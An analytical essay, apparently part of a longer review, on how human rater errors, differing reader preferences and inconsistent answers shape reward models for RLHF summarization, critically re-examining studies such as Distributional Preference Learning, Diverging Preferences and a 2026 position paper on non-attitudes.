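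Hosking and colleagues suggest using a curated pool of trained and incentivized raters. The gap between their own annotations and the crowdworkers' shows how much more a careful reader can find, but not that training would close it. For *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), annotators studied examples and passed a quiz on hard cases before they began. Two people judged each sentence and had to cite evidence from the source if they called it unfaithful. That requirement helps prevent annotators from marking faithful sentences as unfaithful. To catch missed errors, they would also need to cite evidence for the sentences they approve.

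Their other suggestion is to use several raters and combine the answers carefully. The way they combined marks in their own study could make detection worse. They took the majority of four raters and counted a tie as half an error. Suppose each rater independently spots a real error 30% of the time. At least three of the four spot it 8.4% of the time and exactly two do so 26.5% of the time, so the combined mark averages

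0.084 + 0.265 / 2 = 0.22,

which is worse than one rater alone. The chance that at least one of the four spots it is 76%. For errors that are easy to miss, it makes more sense to treat any single mark as a reason for a second look, accepting more false alarms. As with any shared bias, this won't help if all four overlook the same confident mistake.

### Help with checking

Letting raters use a search engine evidently wasn't enough in the 2023 study. For summaries, *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* reports that finding the relevant passage in the source takes the most time, so software that points raters to likely passages addresses the right problem. But raters may then read only those passages and miss a contradiction elsewhere.

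Models can also search for the errors. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) reports that language models are commonly the automatic judges that agree best with people. But if people average over sentences, a judge can agree with them by averaging too. The best checker in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) achieved 84% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful outputs) against human labels. It tended to miss unsupported claims, and some of the human labels were wrong.

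An imperfect checker can still save raters time by narrowing down which sentences they check. Depending on the benchmark, 50% to 89% of the sentences flagged by all five of Zhang and colleagues' models contained real errors. But a rater who checked only those sentences would miss any errors that the models missed. Checking a random sample of unflagged sentences as well would show how common missed errors are.

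Some developers remove raters from this part of training. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) uses a detector to find unsupported claims in medical summaries, has the model revise them, and trains it to prefer the revision. Clinicians then count the remaining errors in the trained model's summaries. Ye and colleagues use a similar method but rely on automatic metrics for both training and testing. One of their training metrics, like AlignScore, checks whether the source implies the summary, so part of the improvement could come from errors that both metrics share. The clinicians' count doesn't have that weakness, and clinicians have good reason to read the whole record.

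## Raters who want different summaries

More careful checking can settle whether a summary misrepresents its source, but not how long the summary should be. Someone skimming Reddit may want one sentence about the wedding post, while someone about to give the writer advice needs the details. Raters who disagree for this reason haven't made a mistake, but a reward model that gives each summary a single score still has to combine their preferences.

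### Order without intensity

Suppose 55% of readers slightly prefer a short summary and 45% need a long one:

| Readers | Value of the short summary | Value of the long summary |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1 | 0.8 |
| 45% | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.89 |

If each rater picks the summary they value more, the short one wins 55 to 45, even though raters value the long one much more on average. The fitted reward is therefore higher for the short summary by ln(55/45), or about 0.20. With the KL penalty OpenAI used in 2020, the optimal policy's odds of writing the short summary rather than the long one would be about 55 times the starting model's.

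The votes would be the same if the 55% had no use for the long summary (value 0) and the 45% liked the short one almost as much as the long one (0.8). The short summary would then have the higher average value, 0.91 to 0.45. A comparison records which summary a person prefers but not by how much, so we can't tell the two populations apart however many votes we collect. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that no method can always rank options by average value from such comparisons alone. In their example, most users of a college admissions chatbot have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. A chatbot trained on users' choices learns to leave the grant out, which helps most users a little and hurts low-income users a lot.

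This proof assumes that people always pick the option they value more. Real raters are less consistent, and their inconsistency gives some information about how strongly they prefer one option to another. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies people who each choose according to their own Bradley–Terry model. In the example, a reader would pick the short summary with probability σ(b × (value of short − value of long)), where a higher b means more consistent choices.

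| b | Mild preference for short: pick short | Need long: pick long | Short's share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 73% | 42% |
| 5 | 73% | 99% | 41% |
| 10 | 88% | over 99.9% | 48% |
| 20 | 98% | over 99.9% | 54% |

The long summary wins unless the readers with a mild preference pick the short one more than about 91% of the time. People who hardly care often pick the summary they like slightly less, so their side gets fewer votes. If raters chose more consistently, which is usually a sign of better data, the result could therefore be worse for readers on average.

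Inconsistency only partly solves the problem. Gölz and colleagues define a method's distortion as the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method achieves. In the example with perfectly consistent readers, it is 0.89/0.55, or about 1.6. With values between 0 and 1, b = 5 and one comparison per person, they show that every method has a distortion of at least 2.5 for some population. The worst case for RLHF grows at least in proportion to b, and can grow exponentially when the policy has to stay close to its starting model. If researchers don't draw the two options in each pair independently, no limit based on b holds. OpenAI's 2020 data meets that last condition, because many of its comparisons deliberately paired a reference with a machine-written summary. These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues don't estimate the distortion for typical populations.

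### How the pool changes the ranking

Now add a medium-length summary. Suppose 55% of readers rank the three summaries short, medium, long, and 45% rank them medium, long, short. The short summary beats each of the others 55–45. If raters compare every pair equally often, the fitted reward nevertheless puts the medium one first:

| Pair | Actual share choosing the first | Share predicted by the fitted reward |
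|---|---|---|
| Medium or short | 45% | 63% |
| Medium or long | 100% | 82% |
| Short or long | 55% | 73% |

A single reward per summary can't reproduce all three results, because fitting the votes for one pair more closely makes the fit for another pair worse. For each pair, the slope of the loss is the predicted share minus the actual share. At the best fit, these slopes sum to zero across the pairs a summary appears in, so its predicted win rates have the same total as its actual ones. The totals are 1.45 for medium (0.45 + 1.00), 1.10 for short (0.55 + 0.55) and 0.45 for long (0 + 0.45). A higher reward always means a higher predicted total, so medium must get the highest reward, followed by short and then long.

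Ranking options by their average win rate against all the others is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting a single Bradley–Terry reward always produces this ranking when people's choices depend on something missing from the reward model's input, which they call "hidden context". It could be who the rater is, which instructions they followed or what kind of mistake they tend to make.

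If researchers drop the long summary from the pool, short beats medium 55–45, even though no rater's preferences have changed. Medium was ahead with the long summary in the pool because every rater prefers medium to long, while only 55% prefer short to long.

The result also depends on how often raters compare each pair. In this example, the short summary overtakes the medium one once raters compare those two more than 4.5 times as often as each of the other pairs. Near-copies can have the same effect. If the pool contains nine almost identical medium summaries instead of one, the short summary moves narrowly ahead, because each medium summary now ties with its copies in most of its comparisons. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) notes that developers can merge exact duplicates before training, but it calls protection against exact duplicates a very weak guarantee, since a near-copy might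 differ by a single synonym.

The Borda ranking may still be reasonable. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) describes five people choosing one of three colors. Three rank blue first and red second, and the other two rank red first and blue last. Red wins the Borda count 7 to 6, which the paper calls counterintuitive because the majority's favorite loses. But nobody ranks red last, and a compromise acceptable to everyone may be the better choice. The medium summary is a similar compromise. Whether it is better than the short one depends on how much each group would give up, which the votes again don't show.

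The Borda count also rewards dishonest answers. If the 55% falsely reported preferring long to medium, medium's total would fall from 1.45 to 0.90 and short would come first. Raters paid by a developer have little reason to do this, but users whose feedback changes a product they rely on might have more.

The theorem assumes unlimited data and a separate reward for every option. An actual reward model is trained on a handful of summaries per post and has to generalize to other posts. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) relays a related objection, that elections have a fixed list of candidates, while a language model has a vast space of possible outputs and changes as researchers collect data. So the exact Borda ranking may not apply to any particular post. The reward probably still depends on the pool, because the model learns how much to reward length from the lengths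 in its training pairs.

A single reward ranks options by average value if opinions about each one vary independently and by the same amount. The first example breaks this condition because readers' values range from 0 to 1 for the short summary but only from 0.8 to 1 for the long one. The ranking can be wrong even when a majority prefers the option with the higher average in every pair. In an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, option A has a value of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest, B has a value of 3 for 90% and 1 for the rest, and C has a value of 2 for everyone. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and a majority prefers A to B, A to C and B to C. But A's win rates against the other two options add up to 1.2 and B's add up to 1.3, so the reward model ranks B first.

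### What people disagree about

All of this matters only if raters really do want different things. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in two sets of chatbot comparisons, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, where several people had judged each pair. Leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, people favored opposite responses on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers read samples of these contested pairs and noted the likely causes, sometimes more than one per pair. The table gives the most common:

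| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. The finding on length is especially relevant to summaries. Raters as a group tend to favor longer text, but these data suggest that individuals want different lengths, which an average preference hides.

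However, the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the responses. Most pairs of chatbot responses differ in length, so a difference in length doesn't show that length caused the disagreement. A rater who chose the shorter response might have missed something in the longer one. The researchers agreed moderately with one another on the causes (kappa of about 0.59). Asking the raters for their reasons would be a better test, though some may have had no settled preference to report.

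Reward models hardly distinguished contested pairs from agreed ones. Zhang and colleagues trained one model to predict HelpSteer2 scores combined across annotators. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner and 1.34 points when they had strong preferences in opposite directions. A language model acting as judge also picked a winner about as often in contested MultiPref pairs (73.8%) as in agreed ones (73.1%).

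Training a Bradley–Terry model on every annotator's answer, instead of the majority's, should in theory shrink the gap between its scores for two responses when annotators disagree about which is better. But it didn't help the model identify these contested pairs by their smaller gaps. When the researchers drew one contested pair and one agreed pair from MultiPref, the contested pair had the smaller gap only 44% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Contested responses may often differ sharply in length or format, and a reward model could score that as a large difference in quality.

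### Rewards with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose replacing the single reward with a distribution of values for each output. One version predicts a mean and a standard deviation. The other predicts probabilities for ten evenly spaced values. Training makes it likely that a value drawn for the chosen output exceeds one drawn for the rejected output. The method also produces a measure of how much hidden context affects a dataset:

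r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within outputs).

An r² of 1 means the text explains all the variation in value. The lower the r², the more of that variation depends on something missing from the reward model's input.

They tested the method on chatbot comparisons judged by two criteria, helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-3.5 relabeled half of the comparisons by the opposite criterion, so the prompt didn't indicate which one applied. With the version that predicts a mean and a standard deviation, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data but 0.53 for the mixture, so the method detected the conflict without access to the criteria. The other version gave lower values (0.63, 0.53 and 0.41), so r² is useful for comparing datasets only under the same version.

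The researchers then gave the reward models pairs of responses to "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. In each pair, one response was safe and the other harmful.

| Reward model | Trained on | Scored the harmful response higher | Matched people's choice of the more helpful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single number | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single number | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
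| Single number | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Same, cautious scoring | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten values | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Same, cautious scoring | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Cautious scoring rates each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution instead of the mean. Without this rule, both distributional models did worse than the single-number model, so all of the improvement came from the rule. The distribution shows where people or criteria conflict, but someone still has to decide how to handle the conflict.

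In the first example, cautious scoring would choose the long summary, because its lowest value is 0.8 and the short one's is 0. But cautious scoring lets a small group with strong objections outweigh everyone else. That makes sense for dangerous instructions, but for summaries it might favor bland ones that nobody strongly dislikes.

Zhang and colleagues built a similar model that also learned from ties and from whether a preference was slight or strong. On MultiPref, it predicted people's choices about as accurately as an ordinary reward model (66.4% against 66.3%). Given one contested pair and one agreed pair, it identified the contested one 61.5% of the time, which is better than the ordinary model, but it would still mislabel many pairs.

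### Separating quality from disagreement

Another problem with predicting both a mean r and a standard deviation s is that votes alone don't fix their scale. Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two yes-or-no labels, or anchors, for individual responses. The labels record whether a response is better than a low threshold τ₁ and a higher threshold τ₂, so together they rate it as bad, normal or good.

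Suppose shares q₁ and q₂ of judgments place a response above the two thresholds. Converting each share to a number of standard deviations, z = Φ⁻¹(q), gives two equations with two unknowns:

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂), r = τ₁ + s × z₁.

With thresholds at 0 and 1, a summary that 84% of readers place above 0 and 50% place above 1 has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A second summary that 69% place above 0 and 50% place above 1 has the same mean but a standard deviation of 2, so readers disagree more about its quality.

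The researchers trained reward models on four datasets in which judges had disagreed. These are results for two of them, using a 3-billion-parameter model and anchors from two sources:

| Reward model | MultiPref: RewardBench | MultiPref: human preferences | HelpSteer3: RewardBench | HelpSteer3: human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, vote shares | 71.7% | 59.3% | 79.4% | 60.9% |
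| Mean and spread, no anchors | 73.2% | 57.7% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| With anchors from a reward model | 82.1% | 56.3% | 82.7% | 63.0% |
| With anchors from a language model | 80.4% | 58.2% | 83.8% | 61.4% |

The anchors improved accuracy on RewardBench by 3 to 10 percentage points over ordinary Bradley–Terry training. On the benchmark of human preferences, the anchors lowered accuracy after training on MultiPref and raised it slightly after training on HelpSteer3. These results only weakly support a method meant to represent people's differences better.

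Existing models, not people, supplied the anchors. The anchors therefore add a stronger model's opinion of each response. None of the baselines received this information, which alone could explain much of the gain on RewardBench. The predicted spread is also hard to interpret, because if one automatic judge supplies the anchors, the spread may partly reflect how predictable that judge is rather than how much readers disagree.

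PPO policies trained with the anchored rewards kept their gold scores, while those trained with the unanchored mean-and-spread model quickly got worse, so predicting a spread is evidently not enough to prevent over-optimization. In best-of-N selection, penalizing responses with a large spread raised the gold score, though no people judged the results.

A mean and a standard deviation can also misrepresent readers who disagree. In the first example, the short summary is worth 1 to some readers and 0 to the others, but a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation peaks at 0.55, a value no reader gives it. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead predicts a probability for each rating on a fixed scale, so the predicted distribution can have two peaks.

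### Several acceptable answers

People can prefer different summaries and still be satisfied with the same one. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants whether each response to a prompt was acceptable, without making them choose between responses. For each of 107 prompts about religion, language and other topics on which Malaysians might differ, three participants judged three responses. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority, so keeping only the most popular response would discard another with majority support.

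The high acceptance rate could account for this figure without any difference in cultural perspective. Participants accepted 625 of 963 responses, or 65%. If each judgment were an independent draw at that rate, a response would get at least two votes out of three with probability

0.65³ + 3 × 0.65² × 0.35 ≈ 0.72.

At least two of the three responses would then have majority support on

0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28 ≈ 0.81,

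or about 80% of prompts before rounding, almost exactly what the researchers found. The same assumption predicts that 18% of prompts would have two or more unanimously accepted responses. The observed figure was 21.5%, which is within the sampling error.

In the same study, the response in position A won on 57 prompts, B on 36 and C on 14, although all three positions had majority support about equally often. The tie-breaking rule may account for some of A's lead, because 44 prompts had a tie for first place.

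Discarding an acceptable response doesn't necessarily harm anyone. In all four examples that Chua and colleagues discuss in detail, two of the three participants accepted each discarded response, but all three accepted the winner, so using it would have satisfied everyone who judged those prompts. Discarding a response does more harm when people accept different ones, as in the earlier example where the short summary is worthless to 45% of readers.

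The study shows that a rater who has to pick one summary can't report that both are fine. Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model, so how much this affects a trained summarizer remains to be tested.

### Stating the length or choosing a default

The strongest argument for a single reward is that many of these conflicts come from incomplete requests. A reward model scores a summary together with its prompt, so the prompt can specify the length and purpose. If readers in the first example ask for the length they want and the policy complies, both groups get a summary worth 1 to them. The average rises to 1, compared with 0.89 if everyone gets the long summary and 0.55 if everyone gets the short one.

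The jailbreak experiment supports this argument. Reward models trained on the original labels usually rewarded helpfulness or harmlessness as the prompt required, so the researchers relabeled half of the data to make the conflict harder to resolve. Zhang and colleagues also found that length, format and unclear requests were among the most common causes of disagreement, and a fuller prompt could settle many of those cases.

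Information about the reader could partly serve the same purpose. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) describes reward models that take a person's characteristics as an additional input. But the many readers of a public page all see the same summary at the top.

People also often don't specify what they want, so someone has to choose a default. The model could ask a clarifying question, but developers' evaluations may discourage that. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model grade responses to ambiguous requests, it gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to those that asked what the user meant.

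Leaving the default to the training data is still a choice. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* argues that every method of learning from preferences contains a rule for combining them, whether or not developers chose it deliberately. In Coyne's extension role, the designers can instead set the default in the instructions. If they want to serve readers, they also need to know which readers will ask for something other than the default.

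Suppose the 55% who slightly prefer short summaries never specify a length, while a fraction *a* of the 45% who need long ones do. A short default gives an average value of 0.55 + 0.45*a*, and a long default gives 0.89, so the short default is better if *a* is above about 76%. The right default therefore depends on how many dissatisfied readers ask for a different length, and neither comparisons nor ratings of individual summaries measure that.

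## Whether a rater would give the same answer twice

Readers who want different summaries may each have a real preference, but a rater who picks the short summary of the wedding post on Monday might pick the long one on Thursday. We can't detect this in a dataset with one answer per comparison. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the answers developers use for RLHF don't reflect real preferences, and that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine answers from different people. Their evidence comes from ratings of chatbot answers and harmful requests, not summaries, and some of it is weaker than the headline figures suggest.

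### Four kinds of answer

Part of the argument comes from survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to several political questions correlated poorly from one interview to the next, as if many respondents had no opinion but answered anyway. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. Adding an "I don't know" option can sharply change a survey's results.

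Research on decision-making suggests that answers may also be unstable because people often work out a preference only when asked for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. They may choose A over B yet give B the higher score, or react differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate". A *constructed preference* like this reflects something the person cares about, but it may not last. A rater who notices the error in summary A of the wedding post might choose B, but on another day notice how much B leaves out and choose A.

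Ghafouri and colleagues add two more categories and suggest how to handle each:

| Kind of answer | Typical sign | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Large swings on content that gives no reason for a preference | Drop it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Changes with the wording or with what comes to mind | Ask a better question and interpret the answer cautiously |
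| Measurement artifact | Makes no sense for the content, such as a high score for an obvious failure | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | Mostly stable over time and across wordings | Train on it |

Developers can test a rater's consistency by asking the same question again later, rewording it, changing the order of the items, or checking whether the rater's answers to related questions fit together. None of these tests would detect that two raters consistently interpret "helpful" differently. A rater who always picks the longer summary would also pass a repeat test, so consistency doesn't show that an answer is a good guide to what readers want.

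### How similar were the similar pairs?

The researchers looked for inconsistent ratings in two existing datasets. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked to 21 chatbots and scored the answers from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests from 0 to 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues found near-repeats by comparing prompts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They kept pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

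In PRISM, however, people scored the chatbot's answer, and two answers to the same prompt can differ in quality. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers. In the other 71, the rater may have liked one answer more.

The same problem probably explains a much higher figure in the paper's appendix, where 54.9% of 43,933 PRISM pairs are inconsistent at the same similarity threshold. Participants scored up to four chatbots' answers to each opening message, which gives up to six pairs per conversation and at most 48,066 across the 8,011 conversations. The appendix's 43,933 pairs are about as many as these answers would produce. If the pairs did come from these answers, the 54.9% mostly measures how often people found one chatbot's answer clearly better than another's. The paper also reports that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of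 pairs, which is close enough to 54.9% that it probably comes from the same set of pairs.

In PluriHarms, the 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts. The researchers judged the two prompts equivalent in three pairs, but thought one was more harmful than the other in the remaining four. For example, one prompt asks how a school records grades, while its partner asks what personal details the school keeps on its students. By their classification, 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" ratings differed in the direction they expected.

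Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each original request, ranging from benign to clearly harmful, and kept at most two of them. Two prompts with very similar wording could easily be versions of the same request that were meant to differ in harmfulness.

### Changing the wording

The three equivalent pairs are a better test of whether wording affects judgments. Across them, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

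| Request | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | Gaps over 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where bank executives studied | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| How to find weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| How to override a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

One person rated the first reactor request 100 and the second 0. But the average rating also fell by 15 points, which suggests that many raters saw the same difference. The first request mentions ignoring alarms, while the second mentions maximizing power output and suppressing automatic shutdowns. Someone who knows little about reactors could reasonably find the first more worrying.

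The app requests are stronger evidence of unstable judgments. The average rating barely changed between the two wordings, but more than a fifth of people changed their rating by over 30 points, so some must have raised it and others lowered it. But the first wording includes a promise not to exploit the weaknesses and the second asks for "detailed steps", so a large change could reflect a considered judgment.

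Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people, using two pairs of reworded requests. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points between wordings, but only about 13% of participants changed any rating by 15 points or more. Those two figures are hard to reconcile, and the sample is too small to add much evidence.

### Forty-four repeated items

In PRISM, some people also scored the same chatbot's identical answer to the same prompt more than once. The researchers found 44 pairs of these scores that differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine preference that hadn't yet settled. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Another gave an accurate explanation of geocaching scores of 89 and 15.

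The researchers selected only pairs with a large gap and don't report how many exact repeats had a smaller one, so it doesn't follow that 57% of all repeated ratings are non-attitudes. The same 44 cases could have come from 50 repeats or from 500.

Some of the repeats may also have come from a single occasion. After the opening message, PRISM participants saw two answers at a time from the same chatbot, and the two could be identical. In one of the 44 cases, a user thanks the chatbot for its advice and it replies that it was happy to help with investing the user's money. It seems much more likely that this reply appeared twice on one screen than that two conversations produced it word for word.

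The rater gave those two copies 100 and 50. Kirk and colleagues report that scores cluster at 50 because the system records 50 when someone doesn't move the slider, so the rater may have scored one copy and ignored the other. Four of the nine PRISM examples in the paper, including the greeting, have a score of exactly 50. A 50 from an untouched slider would be a measurement artifact, which developers could prevent by requiring raters to move the slider. But untouched sliders can't explain the scores of 89 and 15, or why the same greeting got both 10 and 100.

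The classification also depends on the researchers' view of what a person could plausibly care about. They labeled all 18 inconsistencies on greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, and none of the four on value-laden questions. They present this pattern as evidence that the categories are meaningful, but they assigned the categories partly by type of content, so some association was almost inevitable.

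All of the non-attitudes that Ghafouri and colleagues identify in PRISM concern greetings, acknowledgments and questions of fact. This pattern also fits poorly with their main concern, which is judgments involving values, and with Converse's finding of unstable answers to political questions.

### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

To find out whether inconsistency affects the combined result, the researchers used a different measure. They sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater and theme

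inconsistency = variance of the ratings within the theme / expected variance of a random set of the same rater's ratings.

Raters whose inconsistency was below the median gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher, on average, than those above it. Across raters, inconsistency and average harm rating had a correlation of −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistent raters are more permissive, so including them makes the combined ratings too lenient.

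But the measure compares ratings of different requests, so it doesn't test whether anyone would give the same answer twice. Consider two hypothetical raters who each judge five requests about weapons and five about office software:

| Rater | Weapons | Office software | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges by topic | 90, 90, 90, 90, 90 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0 |
| Judges each request | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | about 1 |

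A value near 1 means that ratings within a theme vary as much as randomly selected ratings, which the researchers interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences. But the second rater might give the same ten ratings a month later.

This could also explain the 13.2-point difference. A rater who gives a high rating to every request on a dangerous subject will have a higher average and less variance within that theme than one who rates the milder requests lower. PluriHarms deliberately includes many borderline requests, so raters had many chances to make such distinctions.

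The paper's other headline result is that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests. The appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly draws five raters and takes a majority vote, counting a rating above 50 as harmful. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 requests, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. If the simulation used all 150 requests, 17 is 11.3% of them, and the two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%. The headline figure may therefore combine both counts.

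Filtering here removes half the raters rather than a few unreliable ones. The remaining half gives higher ratings on average, so some borderline requests will cross the threshold. Dividing raters by strictness would have a similar effect even if every rater were perfectly consistent. The simulation therefore shows that the choice of raters affects the results, but not that the smaller group's verdicts are better.

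The researchers' analysis gives another reason to doubt that removing raters is the right remedy. After they accounted for traits such as age, education and politics, which predicted almost nothing, the variance in inconsistency was 0.008 between raters and 0.036 between themes, with another 0.026 unexplained. Lasting differences between raters thus made up only about 11% of the total. If the measure captures anything useful, these results suggest looking first at the themes on which ratings vary most.

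### Noise, carelessness and cost

Developers of reward models can account for inconsistent answers by extending the Bradley–Terry model to allow for noisier raters or harder items. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be reasonable. But they argue that a noise model doesn't distinguish this person from someone who has no preference, or from someone whose choice depends on which option appears first.

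How much that distinction matters depends on how people answer when they have no preference. If they choose at random, their answers pull the reward difference towards zero, and developers mainly need more data. If they tend to choose the longer summary, more data of the same kind won't correct the bias. Removing inconsistent answers would also remove information about how strongly people feel, which follows from Gölz and colleagues' work on distortion.

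Another objection is that the raters were careless. The researchers respond that people who pass attention checks are still inconsistent, but they give no figures for this group. They also point out that inconsistency varies with wording and content. That doesn't rule out carelessness, because people may pay less attention to a greeting than to a question about abortion.

The cost of repeating items is a more practical concern. In the paper's example, five people each rate 2,000 items at $0.50 per rating, so repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. The researchers recommend including at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, with at least 20 other items between repeats.

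Twenty repeats per rater would give a reasonable estimate of consistency across a large project, but not for an individual. If a rater's true repeat rate is 70%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, so the measured rate could easily be 60% or 80%. A developer who removed everyone who measured below 65% would lose many raters by chance. The 100 repeats per rater in the paper's example would cut the standard error to under 5 points.

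Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that whether filtering or weighting answers by these tests improves a reward model is an open question. The nearest evidence on summaries isn't encouraging, since OpenAI's researchers found in 2020 that removing raters with poorer agreement didn't help. But they measured agreement with other people, and a rater can disagree with others and still give the same answer every time.

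### The same comparison three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a more direct test, which used comparisons instead of scores and had a known delay between judgments. Participants compared two chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. One answer in each pair drew on stored information about the participant. Ten participants came back three days later and judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of the 75 repeated comparisons, or 68%.

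Participants repeated "much better" choices more often than "slightly better" ones (34 of 46 against 17 of 29), but the gap is only about 1.4 standard errors, even if the 75 comparisons from ten people are treated as independent. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of those who didn't repeat their choice may have picked that instead of switching to the other answer. But the researchers had selected pairs whose answers differed substantially, and people might be less consistent on ordinary pairs.

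A 68% repeat rate doesn't mean that the other 32% of answers were meaningless. Leaving ties aside, people might have a mild preference on every pair and choose their favorite 80% of the time. They would then give the same answer twice with probability

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

Or they might have a firm preference on 36% of pairs and flip a coin on the rest:

0.36 + 0.64 × ½ = 0.68.

The first group has only weak preferences, while most of the second group's answers are non-attitudes. Asking a third time wouldn't help to tell them apart, because both groups would give the same answer all three times on 52% of pairs. The predictions differ only from the fourth answer on:

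| Result of asking four times | Mild preference on every pair | Firm preference on 36%, coin flips on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer every time | 41% | 44% |
| Three to one | 44% | 32% |
| Two to two | 15% | 24% |

Repeating a question once can therefore measure how consistent people are, but it can't distinguish people with no preference from people with a weak one. Asking everyone four times would be expensive, and people might remember their earlier answers. This may be why Ghafouri and colleagues relied so heavily on their own judgment of the content.

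### No repeat test for summary preferences

There is no known test of whether raters give the same answer when they compare the same summaries twice, and there are no known repeated labels by one rater in the TL;DR comparisons. The released TL;DR data may still contain some, which could be looked for using the anonymous rater ID attached to each comparison.

The closest check is in *FABLES* (2024), which asked people who had read a book to judge whether the claims in five machine-written summaries of it were faithful. For five of the books, it compared each person's labels on the first and last summaries wherever both made the same claim. This tests whether readers judge accuracy consistently, but not whether they would choose the same summary again, which also depends on how they weigh accuracy against coverage and length.

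Asking raters to judge the same comparisons twice would make the existing agreement rates easier to interpret. Different raters agreed on 72% of OpenAI's training comparisons. If each rater would also repeat their own choice only 72% of the time, unstable answers could explain all of the disagreement. If they would repeat it 95% of the time, most of the disagreement would come from lasting differences between raters, either in what they want from a summary or in how carefully they read. Collecting more answers per comparison would help in the first case, but in the second a developer would have to find out why the raters differ.

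Showing raters 200 of their earlier comparisons again a few weeks later would measure the overall repeat rate to within about 3 percentage points (one standard error). These extra judgments would be a small addition to the more than 64,000 that OpenAI collected.
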